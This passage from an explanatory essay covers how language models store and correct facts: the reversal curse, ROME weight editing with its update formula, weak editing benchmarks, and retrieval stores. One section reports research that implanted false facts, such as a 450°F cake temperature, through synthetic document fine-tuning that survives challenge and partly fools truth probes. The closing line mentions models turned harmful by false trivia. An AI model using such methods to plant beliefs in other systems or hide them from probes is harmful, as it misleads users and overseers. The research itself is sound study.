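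Next-word training may explain the reversal failure. Training on a sentence that mentions A before B adjusts the weights to make B more likely after A, but it doesn't necessarily make A more likely after B. Controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) support this account. The models could handle inverse relations, and the failure largely disappeared when training included both orders. A fair test needs a reversal that follows from the original fact, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B isn't always enough. For example, if Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, the correct reversal is that he is her son, not that he is her mother.

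GPT-4 could name a parent for 79 per cent of the celebrities on Berglund and colleagues' list, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which would lower the second figure. But Llama-1 models without that training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

Newer models are better at recalling facts in reverse. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. If an article mentions the band Oasis and then the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig, a direct question asks for the club and a reverse question asks for the band. When GPT-5 answered immediately, it got 82.9 per cent of direct questions and 74 per cent of reverse questions right. When it could think in writing first,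 the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

These results don't show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact it was trained on in only one order. Other texts may state Wikipedia facts in the reverse order, so the model could have learned many of them in both directions.

The percentages cover only facts that the model had stored, meaning it could supply the answer when given the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But without thinking, the strongest models couldn't reliably recall 26 to 34 per cent of all the facts across four differently worded questions. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of those it hadn't stored. The written steps may supply a cue that the question lacks, much as imagining the road can help a driver remember a turning.

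In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions but can't recall it in one. This conclusion may be too strong, because a model that sees "Oasis" among the options could check whether Oasis leads to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. Under either explanation, only some cues can retrieve the knowledge, and the order of words in training seems to matter more here than practice.

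### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two forms directly. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 3,600 training examples about invented celebrities or put all the examples in its prompt. They then gave the model a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right name and three wrong ones.

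The model answered almost every question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning, although guessing would score 25 per cent. The fine-tuned model always preferred wrong names that had followed a description in training, whatever description the question contained. The near-zero score therefore reflects this strong preference as well as the model's failure to reverse the facts.

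The prompt's advantage was smaller on other tests. One test used statements with nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Lampinen and colleagues suspect that such words make a long prompt harder to use. Another test used 2,200 short articles about invented categories, organised like real categories of animals and objects. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this test, perhaps because other facts in the articles gave the model another way to work out the answer. The prompt hardly helped with categories that had only one fact in the articles. A smaller version of Gemini sometimes did worse with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

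Their remedy uses the model's ability to reason about text in its prompt to improve its training data. Before fine-tuning, a model reads each sentence and writes down what follows from it. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it can write that zax are shorter than trillips. It also reads each document alongside the others and writes down conclusions that depend on more than one. The researchers then add these inferences to the training text.

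After training on the larger set, the model did about as well on the celebrity reversals as it had with the facts in its prompt, and it often did better on the articles. But it learned each reversed sentence as another sentence rather than learning to reverse facts in its weights, so the remedy covers only the inferences that a person or model writes out beforehand.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

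Correcting an old fact is harder than adding a new one, because the weights already favour the old answer. Knowledge editing tries to change that answer directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called ROME (rank-one model editing), with the example of changing the Space Needle's location in the model from Seattle to Paris.

They first looked for the parts of the network that supply such facts, by running it three times on the same text:

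1. In the clean run, the network reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record its internal activity.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the network usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one piece of the recorded activity, at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that piece matters.

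Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward networks in the middle layers, so Meng and colleagues proposed that these networks look up facts about a subject once its name is complete.

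ROME edits a layer chosen in advance from the search's average results (layer 6 in the model GPT-J) instead of repeating the search for each fact (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023).

Within that layer, ROME treats one table of weights, W, as a lookup table. Multiplying W by a vector that identifies the subject, the key, gives a vector that describes the subject, the value. The edit has three steps:

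1. **Find the key.** The network reads "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts, and the average of its activity is the key, k\*.
2. **Find the new value.** A search finds a vector, v\*, that would make the network answer "Paris" if the layer produced it. The search also tries to keep the network's continuation of "Space Needle is a" unchanged, so that the tower remains a tower.
3. **Change the table.** ROME replaces W with the new table

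Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it reduces the disturbance to other facts. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the fraction's last part cancels and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*). For any other key k, the output moves by the same difference, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

If this ratio is 0, the edit does not affect the other subject. If it were 0.3 for another Seattle landmark, that landmark's value would receive 30 per cent of the change meant for the Space Needle.

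ROME overwrites the association in that layer, whereas Soar's repair adds a rule that overrides the old one. ROME's edit also leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this pattern can help to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact that was changed.

### What should move with the tower

On a standard test with GPT-2 XL, models edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. But if the Space Needle really were in Paris, other answers would have to change too, and some would have to stay as they are:

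| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Space Needle in? | United States | France |
| What language do most people nearby speak? | English | French |
| How do you get there from the Louvre? | Fly to Seattle | Cross Paris |
| Is the Space Needle among the landmarks of Paris? | No | Yes |
| Which city is Pike Place Market in? | Seattle | Seattle |

Changing one fact leaves open which related facts should change with it. The Space Needle was built for a world's fair in Seattle, so if an edit places the tower in another city, either the fair was held there too or the tower was moved later.

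An edit can also affect some related outputs. Budding describes a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, which then generated text about passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. But Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location in the model doesn't change which landmarks it lists for a city, and changing that list would need a second edit.

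*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated sentences. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris shouldn't complete "The Space Needle is not in" with "Paris". Yet edited models gave the new answer almost as often after negated prompts as after ordinary ones. This suggests that much of the apparent success of editing comes from linking a name to a word, regardless of what the rest of the sentence means.

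The usual measures wouldn't reveal this. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) defines three of them. Efficacy is the share of cases in which the new answer is more probable than the old one, generalisation is the same share for reworded prompts, and locality is the share of neighbouring facts for which the original answer remains more probable than the new one. A model that gave the new answer, "Paris", a 2 per cent chance and the old one, "Seattle", 1 per cent would count as a success on efficacy, even if it was far more likely to say something else. None of the three measures covers questions about the country or the route from the Louvre.

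### Ordinary questions and a thousand edits

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to correct real mistakes. They collected questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, edited the model to correct one answer at a time, and scored each result in two ways.

| Method | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0% | 61.1% |
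| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT, an extension of ROME to many facts | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE, which adds a memory module to the network | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE, which also adds a memory module | 98.3% | 1.2% |

The usual test gives the model a lot of help. If the model is asked to name the photographer Grete Stern's husband, Horacio Coppola, and gets the first token wrong, the test supplies the correct one before asking for the next. It also cuts off the output at the length of the right answer and gives credit for partial matches. In the realistic test, the model generates its whole answer, including where it ends, and another language model grades the result. Models edited with WISE and GRACE did badly mainly because they added false information after a correct answer.

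Putting ordinary instructions before the question lowered GRACE's score on Llama-3-8b from 99.8 to 41.2 per cent, with the other generous settings still in place. ROME's score fell only from 98.5 to 93.0 per cent.

Single edits did little harm to unrelated facts in these experiments. But an operator would need to make many corrections over time, and when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 in succession, average success fell to about 10 per cent. One possible cause is that, under ROME's formula, each later edit also shifts the value for any earlier subject whose key overlaps with the new one. Yang and colleagues also cite research in which editing damaged a model's performance on other tasks. The models they tested had 7 or 8 billion weights, so the exact figures may not apply to much larger ones.

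### Teaching a false baking temperature

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false fact. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that Claude had written. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent method for editing weights directly. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model wrote varied texts, such as news articles and textbook passages, from a world where the fact is true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these texts mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

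One of the 24 false facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply the models held each fact in three ways:

- **Generality.** They gave the model tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text, or had Claude argue against the fact over four turns.
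- **Internal representation.** They trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones, using the network's internal activity, and checked how the probes classified the implanted fact.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact without making the model's answers consistent. Prompting did well on generality, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Models trained on documents usually used the fact in new tasks and defended it in argument. Training on a wide variety of documents worked much better than training on paraphrases alone.

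In another experiment, with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning also had almost no effect on how often the model's answers agreed with what it had learned. One answer mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still gave 450°F.

The main exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

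Ordinary probes classified most of the falsehoods implanted through invented documents as true. A stricter set, trained on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, could still distinguish most of the falsehoods from the true facts. It failed only on the most plausible ones, which were all the events after the model's original training and three of the five conceivable events before it. This doesn't show that the model disbelieved the other falsehoods, because the invented documents contained more words that signal surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that difference.

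The recent events are probably the closest comparison for someone who wants to update a model, because the model has little old information to replace. They are also the easiest test, since the unedited model already treated many of the false versions as plausible. The judge skipped ambiguous answers, so the reported rates exclude them.

The training also caused an early version of the model to bring up its new fact when answering unrelated questions. The researchers reduced this by adding the web pages and putting a marker at the start of each invented document.

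### Where to put a correction

Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and keep the correction outside the model, in a database or collection of documents. Software searches the database or documents for relevant entries and copies them into the prompt.

| Place | What the correction reaches | How long it lasts | Main side effects and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Answers given while the correction is in the prompt, often including reversals and consequences | As long as it stays there | Uses context, and the model may drop it when challenged |
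| External store | The same, if the search finds the right entry | Until someone changes the entry | The search may miss the entry or return the wrong one |
| Direct edit to the weights | Mainly questions close to the edited one | Until later edits or training disturb it | May change related subjects, and many edits undermine one another |
| Training on documents | Many indirect questions and tasks | Until further training changes it | May surface in unrelated answers, and is hard to undo |

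The external store looks like the best choice for facts that change often, such as prices or the holder of an office, because an entry is as easy to read and correct as a line in a skill file. The main weakness is search, as it was for agents that had to find the right skill file. If the search fails, the model uses the old answer in its weights.

Changing the weights makes more sense when the correction has to affect tasks where nobody would think to look it up. For example, a baker's request for a maintenance budget is unlikely to trigger a search for cake temperatures. But the new weights don't record why the answer changed or what else depends on it. MYCIN's developers had the same difficulty with rules whose reasons were missing.

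### Correcting a skill

To edit a fact, ROME needs its subject and its answer. A skill, such as approving refunds or simplifying equations, has to work on cases that nobody has listed, so there may be no single answer to replace. Changing a fact can still change behaviour that depends on it. Slocum and colleagues' models, for instance, used the new temperature when they wrote code for an oven. But changing a fact does not correct a procedure that is itself wrong.

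Most of the evidence concerns teaching a procedure rather than correcting one. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions, some with the question first ("Answer this question with that") and others with the answer first ("Answer with that when you see this question"). Of the instructions that training hadn't illustrated with an example, the models followed more than 80 per cent when the question came first, but fewer than 7 per cent, probably by chance, when the answer came first. Both versions express the same rule, but the models learned to act on it only when the condition came before the action.

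Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure loosely based on calculus. Its rules turn 35ˣ into x³⁵, sin(x) into meep(x), and a product of two expressions into the original product plus the product of their transformed versions. The model had to apply these rules to combinations it hadn't seen. With few examples, it generally did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them, though fine-tuning improved steadily as the number of examples grew.

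Adding a line naming the kinds of expression involved also improved fine-tuning on eight examples, but only if the line came before the answer. This suggests that the model benefited from writing the line each time before it answered, and may not have learned a better procedure in its weights.

In *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave older models hints in the prompt, either the facts needed for a problem or a general plan for solving it. Facts reduced errors more than plans on most of the 13 sets of questions, but plans helped more with elementary arithmetic and one set of common-sense questions. Larger models gained more from facts than from plans. These models may have needed more than a description of a procedure to carry it out, but none had a faulty procedure to give up.

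The closest example to correcting a habit is the retraining of models that had become harmful after learning false trivia. The retraining changed what the models said about themselves more than how they behaved.
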